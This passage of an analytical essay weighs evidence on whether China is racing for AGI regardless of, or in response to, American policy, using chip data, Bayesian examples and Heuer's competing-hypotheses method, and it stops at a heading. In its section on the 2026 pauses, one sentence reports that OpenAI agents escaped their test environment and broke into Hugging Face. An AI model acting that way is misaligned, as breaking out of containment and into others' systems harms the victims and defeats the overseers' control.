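Smuggling accounts for much of the uncertainty about China's computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, roughly a third of the country's computing power. It also reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggled chips show that some buyers will pay a premium and run legal risks, but they aren't evidence of a secret state project, since ordinary cloud companies have their own reasons to want them.

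Even legal sales are hard to measure. In May 2026 Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of the Chinese market was zero. *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the forecaster TrendForce expects Chinese chips to take nearly 90% of the market this year. But *Доля Nvidia на китайском рынке ИИ-ускорителей рухнула до 34%* (iXBT, 2026) reports that the research firm IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips shipped to China in the first half of the year, a 34% share. TrendForce covers only high-end chips, which may explain part of the difference between its figure and IDC's, but not why IDC's figure differs from Huang's.

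Announced plans vary just as widely. ByteDance is a private company, and reports of its planned capital spending for 2026 have ranged from $23 billion to $70 billion:

- **December 2025:** 160 billion yuan, about $23 billion, in Pandaily's *ByteDance Plans RMB 160 Billion in Capital Spending for 2026* (2025).
- **May 2026:** more than 200 billion yuan, about $30 billion, in The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion*.
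- **Later in May 2026:** as much as $70 billion, in The Straits Times, whose sources called the figure preliminary and open to change every quarter.

The choice of estimate affects the national total. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of $102 billion for four Chinese companies in 2026, $38 billion below Moody's figure, and the two highest reports about ByteDance alone differ by $40 billion. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's debate called Alibaba's public figures fictitious, without giving evidence, but Alibaba's later accounts suggest that the amount it promised was too low.

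Adding announcements together can count the same money more than once, because a bank's promise to finance AI, a company's investment plan and a province's list of projects can all refer to the same building. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly lines up a $29.6 billion syndicated loan* (2026) describes bank lending to a company that may be planning to spend $70 billion. If ByteDance uses the loan to build data centres, adding it to the planned spending gives almost $100 billion for $70 billion of construction. American totals have a related problem. The Standard's *AI financing driving private credit growth as refinancing risks rise, Moody's says* reports that Moody's has warned of "circular" financing, in which chipmakers, cloud companies and AI developers invest in, lend to and buy from one another.

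### When will and ability look alike

Better figures wouldn't remove the hardest problem, which is that nobody can do more than circumstances allow:

observed effort = the smaller of (effort wanted, effort possible)

In an invented example, China would want 8 million advanced chips if it were racing and 4 million if it only wanted good commercial AI.

| | Chips wanted | Bought if 3 million are available | Bought if 6 million are available |
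|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8 million | 3 million | 6 million |
| Not racing | 4 million | 3 million | 4 million |

Suppose China would buy 4 million chips if it weren't racing to build advanced AI, and more if it were. If only 3 million are available, it would buy all of them in either case. The purchases would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they wouldn't help an analyst tell whether China is racing, however precisely they were counted. If 6 million are available, China would buy more than 4 million only if it were racing, so purchases above that level would be evidence that it is.

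There are signs that China is on the left side of this table. Pandaily's sources said ByteDance could spend significantly more if it could get more advanced chips. Deng links the faster spending of May 2026 to new Chinese-made chips that were expected to ease the shortage. IDC counted about 2 million AI chips shipped in the first half of 2026, roughly the same pace as the 4 million Tom's Hardware gives for all of 2025, although companies were spending far more. However, newer chips do more work, and prices have risen. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, China's factories can't quickly fill the gap because they struggle to make advanced chips in quantity, and its top developers still rely mainly on Nvidia.

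Because chips are scarce, doves can't infer a lack of ambition from China's smaller spending. Hawks can't infer a race from companies buying every chip they can find either, since ordinary cloud businesses would do the same in a shortage. The idle chips that the Skeptic mentioned in early 2025 were better evidence for his view, because someone who is racing doesn't leave chips unused. But some may have been idle because they were in the wrong place or hard to use.

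A rise in chip supply would help distinguish between the first two rows of the table, but the reason for the rise matters. If Chinese factories made the extra chips while American policy stayed the same, continued buying would be evidence of a race. If Washington instead lifted its controls, and China had been racing in response to them, China might want fewer chips just as more became available. It could then look as if it had never been racing.

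Until China's chip supply grows, the best evidence of its intentions is how it uses the chips it has. A government racing to build AGI would put scarce chips into frontier training and let chatbots run slowly, while one that wanted AI widely used would do the reverse. There are no reliable public figures for that split. However, Beijing has told companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad, according to SoylentNews. A government that expected AGI within two years would be unlikely to turn away good chips, but one preparing for a longer race without foreign suppliers might.

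## Testing what China would do if the United States did not seek a lead

All the evidence about Chinese spending, plans and speeches comes from a period when the American government was trying to stay ahead. In the language of causal statistics, China has two potential outcomes: how hard it pursues advanced AI when the United States seeks a lead (E₁), and how hard it would pursue it otherwise (E₀). The effect of American policy is the difference:

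effect = E₁ − E₀

Analysts can only observe how China acts while the United States seeks a lead. Even a spy in the Politburo could only report what China is doing and why, not how its leaders would act in a situation they have never faced.

If each outcome is simplified to "races" or "doesn't race", there are four possibilities:

| | Would race without US lead-seeking | Wouldn't race without it |
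|---|---|---|
| **Races now** | Races regardless | Races in response |
| **Doesn't race now** | Held back by the American lead or the chip controls | No race either way |

People rarely discuss the lower-left possibility. Chinese leaders who think they can't catch a United States determined to lead might settle for diffusion, then reconsider if the United States slowed down and first place became achievable. Lifting the chip controls would also give them the means to pursue it. In that case, the doves would be right that China isn't seeking a lead today, but wrong to expect that to continue if the United States held back.

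Proof that China is racing now would therefore not settle the question. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 60% chance that it is. If it is, he thinks it equally likely to be racing regardless or in response. If it isn't, he sees a 10% chance that it is being held back. On these invented figures, the probability that China would race without American lead-seeking is:

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34

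If a leaked Politburo order then proved that China was racing, the figure would rise to 50%. More proof of the race couldn't raise it higher, because all the remaining uncertainty would be about why China was racing.

"Not seeking a lead" could mean several things. The United States could drop its chip controls while American companies continued at full speed, keep the controls but slow the companies down, or agree to a joint halt with inspectors. China might respond differently to each, so evidence about one doesn't automatically apply to the others.

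### What China had begun before the chip controls

The timing test looks for Chinese efforts that began before American pressure, since these can't have been responses to it. Analysts usually date the pressure from 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them. By then China had published its national AI plan and opened a state-backed institute devoted to AGI, and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that later founded DeepSeek, had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. These controls therefore can't have created Chinese interest in advanced AI.

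But American pressure started before 2022. In 2015 the United States blocked Intel from selling processors to Chinese supercomputing centres. In 2018 it temporarily cut off the telecoms company ZTE from American parts, and a year later it restricted sales to Huawei. A Chinese AI project that began in 2020 therefore started before the AI chip controls, but after the United States had begun trying to restrict China's access to technology.

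The national plan of July 2017 predates most of this, but it may have been a response to foreign progress. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go. That October the Obama White House published a strategic plan for AI research. Two Chinese professors who had advised their government told the New York Times in 2017 that AlphaGo's victory had been a kind of Sputnik moment. The national plan also said that the major developed countries saw AI as a way to become more competitive and secure, and were hurrying to publish plans for it. But Chinese ministries had issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, only two months after the Go match, so they had probably started drafting it before the match.

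Even if China's 2017 plan was a response to AlphaGo and the White House plan, neither was an attempt to hold China back. AlphaGo was a company's achievement, and the White House plan was mostly about research funding and public benefits. If Chinese leaders were reacting to foreign success rather than to American policy, they might race whatever the American government did, because Google and OpenAI would still announce breakthroughs.

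The timing test is almost useless after 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, 54 days after the chip controls, so either event could have caused Chinese AI efforts to speed up in 2023. France and Japan offer a rough comparison, since they faced no such controls and companies in both countries still rushed to build language models that year. Some of the Chinese acceleration would therefore have happened without the controls, though it is hard to say how much.

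### What happened when chip policy tightened and loosened

The dose test checks whether Chinese effort rises and falls with American pressure. The United States has changed its chip policy often enough to make this test possible. In April 2025 it stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, and in July it said it would allow the sales again. In December Trump agreed to sales of the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20.

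Chinese officials remained guarded after the United States loosened its chip export controls. After the July reversal, they questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. When the H200 became available, Reuters reported that Chinese customs had been told to block it, and later in January that Beijing had cleared some purchases. The government kept promoting Chinese chips throughout this period.

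Any government would want an alternative to a supplier that can cut off a chip in April and offer it again in July, whether it needed the chips for AGI or for hospitals. A few months of looser rules also wouldn't lead anyone to cancel a chip factory. So the episode doesn't show that China's effort is independent of American policy. It is some evidence that a Chinese response, once begun, will outlast its cause. Turning away the H20 is also mild evidence against a hurried race, though not against a long one.

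The United States also kept seeking a lead when it loosened the rules. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the United States aimed to sell China enough to keep its developers dependent on American technology. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that in November 2026 Trump suggested Nvidia's Blackwell chips could go to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. To Beijing, such offers would look like another way for the United States to stay ahead.

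Washington also does not vary its policy at random, the way a drug trial assigns treatments. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* quotes Trump as saying, before his visit to China in November, that it was unwise to insult a country just before arriving there, and cites American media reports that he had put off tougher chip limits. If Washington loosens its policy when relations are already improving, China's calmer behavior might be the cause of the loosening rather than its result.

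The United States most recently tightened its chip controls on 16 November 2026. Chinese companies had been using advanced American chips in data centres outside China, so the Commerce Department began requiring licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. These may involve minerals rather than AI, because Beijing's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Reinstating the ban would show that Beijing retaliates against chip controls, but not that the controls make it race for AGI. A large new state training project in 2027 would be more relevant evidence of a race.

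### The American pauses of 2026

In summer 2026 some American laboratories slowed down. In July, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its own model training. More than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories then signed a petition asking Washington to create international tools for deliberately slowing AI development, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). On 12 September Amodei published his call for a slower pace, and Altman and Elon Musk endorsed it within days.

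If China races in response to the United States, these events might have led it to slow down too. There is little sign that it did. OhmyNews' *'AI 위협론', 미국과 중국의 입장은 어떻게 다른가* reports that DeepSeek released a new model and cut its prices on 10 September. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, Chinese models handled about half of all text in the week to 6 September and had been ahead of American ones for 19 weeks. No Chinese laboratory appears to have announced a matching pause. But DeepSeek released its model two days before Amodei's essay, after months of work, and OpenRouter's figures measure how popular models are, not how fast laboratories train new ones.

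The pauses were also too small and too hard to check for China's response to reveal much. Semafor reports that OpenAI had stopped training the model involved in the breach, which sounds narrower than Altman's phrase "own model training". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected the calls for restraint. Chinese officials had no way to find out how much computing power was idle, or for how long.

The American government also opposed slowing down. Trump called the demands to do so part of a "SICK conspiracy" (WYSO, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). A Treasury official said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). After meeting Xi later in September, Trump said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he didn't want to open up American AI to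 China while the United States was so far ahead (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Chinese leaders who believed him had no reason to change their policy.

According to Philstar (2026), Anthropic had said in June that a real pause would require major developers in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop together under rules that everyone could verify. It warned that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead. The events of the summer met none of these conditions.

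A hypothetical calculation shows how weak a test the 2026 pauses were. Suppose a China racing in response to the United States would visibly slow down 60% of the time after a verified American halt, but only 5% of the time after pauses like those of 2026. Suppose also that a China racing regardless would appear to slow down 2% of the time in either case, for reasons of its own. An analyst who began by thinking the two equally likely, and then saw no slowdown, would lower the probability that China was racing in response from 50% to about 29% after a verified halt, but only to about 49% after pauses like those of 2026.

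| American action | No slowdown if racing in response | No slowdown if racing regardless | Likelihood ratio | New probability of "regardless" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses like those of 2026 | 95% | 98% | 1.03 | 51% |
| Verified halt | 40% | 98% | 2.45 | 71% |

On these invented figures, the lack of a Chinese slowdown in 2026 should barely change anyone's mind, although the Treasury official's claim that China won't pause could still be right.

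### Beijing's answer to the calls for a slowdown

In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (2026), published by China's Foreign Ministry, Reuters asked for China's view of the calls to slow down and mentioned Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage would endanger American security. In a three-sentence reply, Guo said that all parties should promote open and inclusive AI, and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper AI governance. He didn't say whether anyone should slow down.

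The English version makes him sound more dismissive of AI's dangers than the Chinese does. In the Chinese text, reproduced in Guancha's *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026), the first item is 散播各种威胁叙事, "spreading all kinds of threat narratives". Given the question, he was probably objecting to the idea that China is a threat, not to warnings about AI.

Bloomberg then asked China's Foreign Ministry to clarify its position, and Guo again neither accepted nor rejected slowing down. In his longer answer, published in the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026* (2026), he said the speed of AI development made it more important to strengthen safeguards against loss of control, and pointed to a new edition of China's AI safety framework, released the day before. He added that a few countries or companies couldn't produce an effective solution alone,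 and that the United Nations should be the main channel.

Much of this was standard language. *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation* (Zhao, 2026) reported that in June, before the pauses, another ministry spokeswoman had said AI shouldn't become a field of confrontation between major powers. The ministry would probably have said something similar in September under any of the three hypotheses. The reference to loss of control does suggest that officials take that danger seriously, but a racing government could say it too.

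Other Chinese reactions were harsher. Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", and a senior security official accused "certain nations" of using their AI advantages to hinder innovation elsewhere. But none of these reactions was to an offer to give up the lead. Amodei wanted to ban sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling, distillation and remote access to chips. He expected this to widen the American lead considerably over three to five years, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义*. Under his proposal, the United States would slow down only as far as that lead allowed.

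China's hostile response is therefore evidence only of how it reacts to a slowdown when the United States also seeks a lead. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told the newspaper that measures like Amodei's could be justified on security grounds, but would become competition policy if Washington judged them by how much they delayed Chinese AI. He thought the two countries could still start with limited, verifiable steps against risks that neither wants. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while Washington was restricting China's access to frontier computing. China's response to an American proposal that spelled this out would be better evidence.

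### What the dialogue and the Shenzhen summit produced

The two governments have agreed to talk about AI more often, but they have announced no limits on developing it. Their trade negotiators discussed it in New York on 20 September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). A few days later, the White House said the new AI dialogue would meet by November, as Berkowitz reported. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that the work had begun. He said the two countries were establishing the channel that both governments had announced in September for promptly warning each other of AI incidents. He also said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

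Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip rule. The Chinese readout included promises of more cooperation on AI and a plan for a stable relationship, but The Straits Times found no major breakthrough. Neither Trump's opening remarks nor the readout mentioned chips, and the White House hadn't published its own readout when CNA reported on the meeting.

The agreement on military AI is the most specific result, but so far only the American side has given details. In Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent says the agreement also rules out letting AI take major military action autonomously, which is much more specific than Xi's call to keep AI under human control. A joint text would show whether Beijing accepts Bessent's version.

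A China racing for AGI could agree to an incident hotline and a rule against autonomous attacks without slowing down, because both would be useful to it and neither restricts the size of a training run. Agreement is therefore weak evidence of restraint. But the dialogue gives the two governments a place to discuss a reciprocal, verified slowdown. If the United States proposed one without asking China to accept a permanent American lead, China's answer would be the best evidence so far of what it would do if the United States did not seek a lead.

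Chinese leaders would also have to believe that the United States would keep its word. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a consultancy, told CNA that Trump was now less able to deliver what he had promised. Chinese leaders who would stop racing if they trusted the United States might continue if they expected American policy to change again.

### Soviet biological weapons after 1969

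In a few past arms races, one side did stop. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered American stocks destroyed. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them, then greatly expanded its own programme in secret. From about 1974 Biopreparat, an organization that also made civilian vaccines and medicines, did much of the work. The wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons.

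The Soviet biological weapons programme is hawks' best historical argument against unilateral restraint, because the Soviet Union expanded it after the United States ended its own. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and Western governments didn't learn the programme's full scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of its institutes, defected in 1989. An anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat.

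The case is less clear evidence of how Moscow would have responded to restraint it believed in. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff reported in 2000 that American intelligence had used double agents to convince Moscow that a secret American programme still existed. If so, the United States had stopped seeking a lead in biological weapons while persuading Moscow that it hadn't. Alibek changed his mind only when he visited American sites in December 1991 and found no weapons programme.

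The expansion also had domestic causes. The biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov warned Soviet leaders that their country was falling behind in molecular biology, and military work was a way to get money for the field. Chinese AI scientists could similarly use the American lead to argue for funding, whatever the US government intends.

The Soviet case makes it more likely that China would continue developing AI, or even speed up, after an American pause it couldn't verify, but it doesn't show that China would ignore a pause it could verify. A laboratory can hide biological weapons work inside a vaccine plant more easily than a company can hide a very large training cluster, although outsiders can't easily tell what a cluster is training. AI also has a commercial value that weaponized smallpox never had. Chinese companies could keep improving their models after an American pause just to win customers,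 so their continued work would be weaker evidence of a secret strategic aim than the Soviet Union's continued weapons work was.

One case also can't show how often restraint fails. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw most short-range American nuclear weapons deployed abroad. Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later, without a treaty. The Soviet Union was close to collapse, so this isn't a typical case either.

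### China's small nuclear force

China's nuclear history has the advantage of being about China rather than another country. By 1967, three years after China's first atomic test, the United States had more than 31,000 warheads, and the Soviet Union later had even more. For about half a century, while both superpowers competed for superiority, China kept only a small force, probably no more than a few hundred warheads. China's leaders thought a few weapons that could survive an attack and be used to retaliate would be enough for deterrence.

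Doves can fairly use this as evidence that China doesn't automatically match an American effort to lead, even in a technology that affects its survival. Poverty was part of the reason at first, but China could have afforded a much larger force by 2000 and still didn't build one.

China's nuclear policy then changed. The Pentagon's estimate of China's warheads rose from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024, and the Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030. Yet in April 2026 a Foreign Ministry spokesman still said that China keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum level required, according to CGTN's *China's nuclear policy injects stability, certainty to the world, says FM spokesperson* (2026). Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026) reports that the Chinese, American and Russian leaders promised in Shenzhen to discuss reducing nuclear risks, but they announced no limits on their arsenals.

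Explanations for China's nuclear build-up differ in the same way as the hypotheses about AI. Hawks point out that China expanded its arsenal after the United States had cut its own by nearly nine tenths from its 1967 level. Fravel, Hiim and Trøan argued in 2023 that Chinese leaders were mainly worried about their force surviving an American attack. On this account, the United States looked more dangerous to Beijing despite having fewer warheads, because it had left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and was developing more accurate conventional weapons. Others put more weight on Xi's wish for great-power status or on a possible war over Taiwan.

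The disagreement matters for any American attempt at restraint in AI, because China might not measure American effort the way the United States does. Even if the United States cancelled a national AGI project and lifted the chip controls, China might still look at the largest private data centres in Texas and conclude that the Americans were racing.

China's decades of restraint in nuclear weapons are only limited evidence that it would hold back in AI. A country with a small nuclear force can deter a much stronger one, so China could stop building when it had enough. Chinese leaders who saw AI mainly as a way to improve the economy might likewise be content to stay a few months behind the United States. But if they believed that the first country to build superintelligence could disarm all the others, a weaker system would not seem enough to them in the way a small nuclear force did.

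## Weighing the evidence and naming what would settle the question

Hawks and doves can still disagree widely after reading the same Chinese plans, because they began with different beliefs and most of the evidence is weak. An example with invented numbers shows how much different kinds of evidence should change their views.

Suppose a hawk puts the chance that China races regardless of US conduct at 60%, that it races in response at 30%, and that it isn't racing for AGI at 10%. A dove's figures are 10%, 30% and 60%. They agree on how probable three possible events would be under each hypothesis:

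| Event | Regardless | In response | Not racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new Chinese plan mentions AGI | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| China begins a state-run frontier build-up during a verified US halt | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| China accepts a verified halt in return for a US one | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

To apply Bayes' rule, each of them multiplies their starting probabilities by the figures in the row, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. For the hawk and the build-up, the products are 0.3, 0.015 and 0.002, which add up to 0.317. The hawk's new probability of "regardless" is therefore 0.3 ÷ 0.317, or about 95%. The next table gives the results for each event separately, using the same starting beliefs each time. Results are listed in the order regardless, in response, not racing.

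| | Hawk | Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 / 30 / 10 | 10 / 30 / 60 |
| Plan mentions AGI | 62 / 31 / 7 | 12.5 / 37.5 / 50 |
| Build-up during a US halt | 95 / 5 / 1 | 65 / 19 / 16 |
| Chinese halt in return | 12.5 / 62.5 / 25 | 1 / 29 / 70 |

The plan barely changes either of their views. Even after twenty more plans like it, the hawk would think "regardless" twice as likely as "in response".

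If China carried out a state-run build-up during an American halt, even the dove would consider "regardless" the most likely hypothesis, while even the hawk would consider it unlikely if China halted too. After a Chinese halt, they would still disagree about whether China had been racing before, but they would agree that American restraint had worked.

China might also do neither, with its companies carrying on as usual and the government saying little. On these figures, the probability of that is 0.45, 0.45 and 0.38 under the three hypotheses. It would leave the hawk at 61 / 30 / 9 and the dove at 11 / 33 / 56, almost where they started. Both give this outcome a chance of more than 40%, so even a verified American halt could easily fail to settle the argument.

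The hawk can't expect in advance that the test will prove him right. If he weights his three possible new estimates of "regardless" by how likely he thinks each outcome is, the average is the 60% he started with, because the events that would raise his estimate are balanced by others that would lower it. Minran Liu makes a similar point in Pearls and Irritations' *We want to know what China wants*, observing that people can read Chinese military expansion, Chinese anger at American deployments and even Chinese fear of containment as signs of ambition, which leaves no evidence that could count against it. A dove who would excuse any Chinese build-up as a precaution has the same problem.

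Real hawks and doves also disagree about the figures in the first table. Suppose the dove thinks a China that isn't racing would have a 20% chance of starting a state-run build-up during an American halt, perhaps to create jobs or to prepare for the Americans changing their minds. The build-up would then raise his estimate of "regardless" to only 27%, not 65%, so it would help if both sides wrote down their figures beforehand.

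### Ten reports of one speech

Suppose a senior Chinese leader mentions AGI in a speech, and ten articles report it. As with the mention in the plan, the probability of the speech is 0.9 under each kind of racing and 0.6 under no race. The dove starts with a 40% probability that China is racing in some way. If he treats the articles as ten independent pieces of evidence, he multiplies by these probabilities ten times and reaches 97.5%. All ten articles report the same speech, so he should multiply only once, which gives 50%.

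Analysts can avoid this by asking how probable each new item is given what they already know. Once a leader has given a speech, newspapers will almost certainly report it whichever of the three hypotheses is true, so the ratio for each article is close to 1. If one reporter has also discovered that the finance ministry set aside money for what the leader promised, the analyst can count the funding as new evidence but not count the speech again.

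Partial overlap is harder to handle. Ten think-tank reports might each contain original interviews, but their authors might all have chosen whom to interview because of the same speech. An analyst can at least group the reports and estimate a single ratio for the group, which is usually easier than estimating ten ratios and correcting for the overlap.

### Heuer's matrix

Many intelligence agencies teach a less mathematical method, which Heuer describes in his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (ACH). He thought analysts usually pick the likeliest explanation by intuition and then look for support, without noticing that the same evidence would fit other explanations. His method has eight steps:

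1. List all the reasonable hypotheses, preferably with people of different backgrounds.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each, including assumptions and things that ought to have appeared but haven't.
3. Make a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and judge each item against every hypothesis before moving to the next.
4. Reconsider the hypotheses and delete evidence that doesn't help to choose between them.
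5. Try to disprove each hypothesis, and provisionally prefer the one with the least evidence against it.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few items that might be wrong or planted.
7. Report the likelihood of all the hypotheses.
8. Name future events that would show the conclusion to be mistaken.

Heuer compares unhelpful evidence to a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but not with what. In his example of whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993, he gives Saddam Hussein's public statement no weight because Saddam might have said the same thing either way. He also warns against ruling out deception just because nobody has found signs of it, since a competent deceiver would leave little evidence.

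A small matrix for China might look like this, with a plus for evidence that fits a hypothesis and a minus for evidence that doesn't:

| Evidence | Regardless | In response | Not racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Five-Year Plan encourages exploring paths to AGI | + | + | + |
| Ding says China will avoid "unrestrained" competition | + | + | + |
| Companies buy all the advanced chips they can get | + | + | + |
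| No central AGI project has come to light | − | − | + |
| Regulators held up Baidu's chatbot for months | − | − | + |

The matrix's columns for the two kinds of racing are identical, so this evidence can't show whether American policy is the cause. An analyst who had spent months collecting similar material could learn from the matrix that he needed a different kind of evidence.

The tally of minuses is less useful. It puts "not racing" first, but neither of the two items against racing is strong. If, as before, a racing government has a 60% chance of leaving no visible central project and a government that isn't racing has a 95% chance, the hawk who sees no project should move from 60 / 30 / 10 to about 57 / 28 / 15. He should still put "not racing" last, although it has no minuses. Dhami (2019) points out that ACH can depart from Bayes' theorem when some hypotheses start out much likelier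 than others, as they do for both hawks and doves.

Counting minuses also favours vague hypotheses. If the analyst added a column for "the leaders haven't decided", almost nothing would count against it, because an undecided government could do nearly anything. The hypothesis would score lower under Bayes' rule, because a hypothesis that allows for everything can't make any particular event very probable. Heuer did warn that the tally is only a rough ranking and that the analyst has to make the final judgement.

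### Does the method improve judgement?

Heuer calls ACH a "surprisingly effective, proven process". The experiments are much less encouraging.

In the experiment that Dhami analyses, 50 British intelligence analysts estimated the probability that a prisoner belonged to each of four fictional tribes. They knew how large each tribe was and how common twelve characteristics were in each. Half had been trained in Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) and had to use it. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other. ACH users missed the correct probabilities by 26 percentage points on average and the others by 21, a difference small enough to be due to chance. ACH users were much better at recognizing which characteristics were informative, but their final answers were no more accurate.

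Adjusting each analyst's four answers to add up to 100% helped far more, cutting the average error for both groups together from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9, but random answers improved by a similar amount when averaged, so that gain doesn't show much collective wisdom. Anyone asking specialists about China's intentions could easily make the same adjustment to their answers.

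One objection is that analysts rarely receive exact percentages. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, therefore used vaguer evidence. They gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases in which a graffiti suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. The evidence included words such as "likely" and reports from informants of varying reliability. ACH users were no more consistent than people who used no method, and both groups changed their minds less than their own reading of the evidence required. The experiment tested consistency rather than accuracy because the cases had no correct answer.

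Karvetski and Mandel also describe an earlier study in which ACH users counted two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency. If analysts of China do the same, a matrix with ten rows for one speech would make the error in the previous example more likely.

Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, tested whether ACH reduces experts' bias toward whoever hired them. They asked 159 people with training in judging witnesses to assess an allegation of child sexual abuse, and told each that the defence, the accuser's side or the court had hired them. Those working for the defence gave more emphasis to evidence that undermined the allegation than those working for the accuser did, and ACH didn't significantly reduce the difference. The comparison group followed normal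 German practice, which already requires experts to consider alternative hypotheses, so the experiment tested only the extra structure that ACH provides. It may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Still, it gives no reason to expect an ACH matrix to make an analyst at a hawkish or dovish organization more impartial.

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) had some successes in the earlier work that Otzipka and Volbert review, such as less confirmation bias among people who weren't professional analysts. None of the studies tested a question that takes years and requires a foreign language, so ACH might still help a team keep track of its reasoning. It makes sense to keep the list of hypotheses, the habit of judging each item against all of them, and the list of future events to watch for. The analyst can replace the pluses and minuses with estimates of how probable the evidence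 would be under each hypothesis, an option Heuer himself suggests.

### Which evidence would help most

The table lists evidence that could change the debate, ranked by how well it distinguishes between the hypotheses and how likely anyone is to obtain it. The ranking is a judgement, and a leaked document could overturn it at any time.

| Evidence | Is China racing? | Regardless or in response? | Can outsiders get it? |
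|---|---|---|---|
| 1. China's answer to reciprocal, verified limits | Helps little | Helps a great deal | Only if Washington makes an offer |
| 2. Use of chips once they are plentiful | Helps a great deal | Helps if US policy changes too | Partly, as supply grows |
| 3. A central AGI project | Helps a great deal | Its timing may help | Probably, if it is large |
| 4. Internal directives | Would nearly settle it | Helps if they give reasons | Rarely, and perhaps decades late |
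| 5. Budget lines | Helps a little | Helps very little | Partly |

Internal directives would rank first as evidence if they were easier to get. A genuine Politburo order to reach AGI before the Americans would settle most of the argument about whether China was racing. It would be weaker evidence of the cause unless the leaders had also recorded their reasons, or what they would do if Washington stopped. An order that released extra money only if the United States began its own project would be extremely useful evidence of the cause. But an analyst can't count on a leak, and would have to consider whether someone had forged the document or released only the alarming half of a discussion.

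Budget lines are easier to find but also easier to misread. A published line for AI may combine spending on hospitals, robots and basic research, and a secret programme could be funded through the defence budget. The most informative item would be a long-term commitment to fund frontier training regardless of sales, though even this would look much the same in either kind of race.

A central project large enough to overtake American companies would be hard to hide. ChinaTalk says it would reconsider its early 2025 verdict if the government or major investors began radically centralizing resources while changing their public tone. Both signs together would be stronger evidence than either alone, because officials can easily change their tone and can centralize chips merely to save electricity. If such a project appeared, its timing would help show whether it was a response to an American one.

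The best evidence that may arrive without diplomacy is how China uses its chips once the shortage ends. Large training runs with no obvious commercial return would be especially informative.

Conversations between Chinese and American specialists are easier to arrange than any of these. A reader who commented on ChinaTalk's debate had the impression from taking part in unofficial dialogues on AI that sceptics about AGI outnumber believers in China. This is useful evidence, but the Chinese government has some control over who attends, and participants are unlikely to know about a secret programme.

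### Evidence that Washington could create

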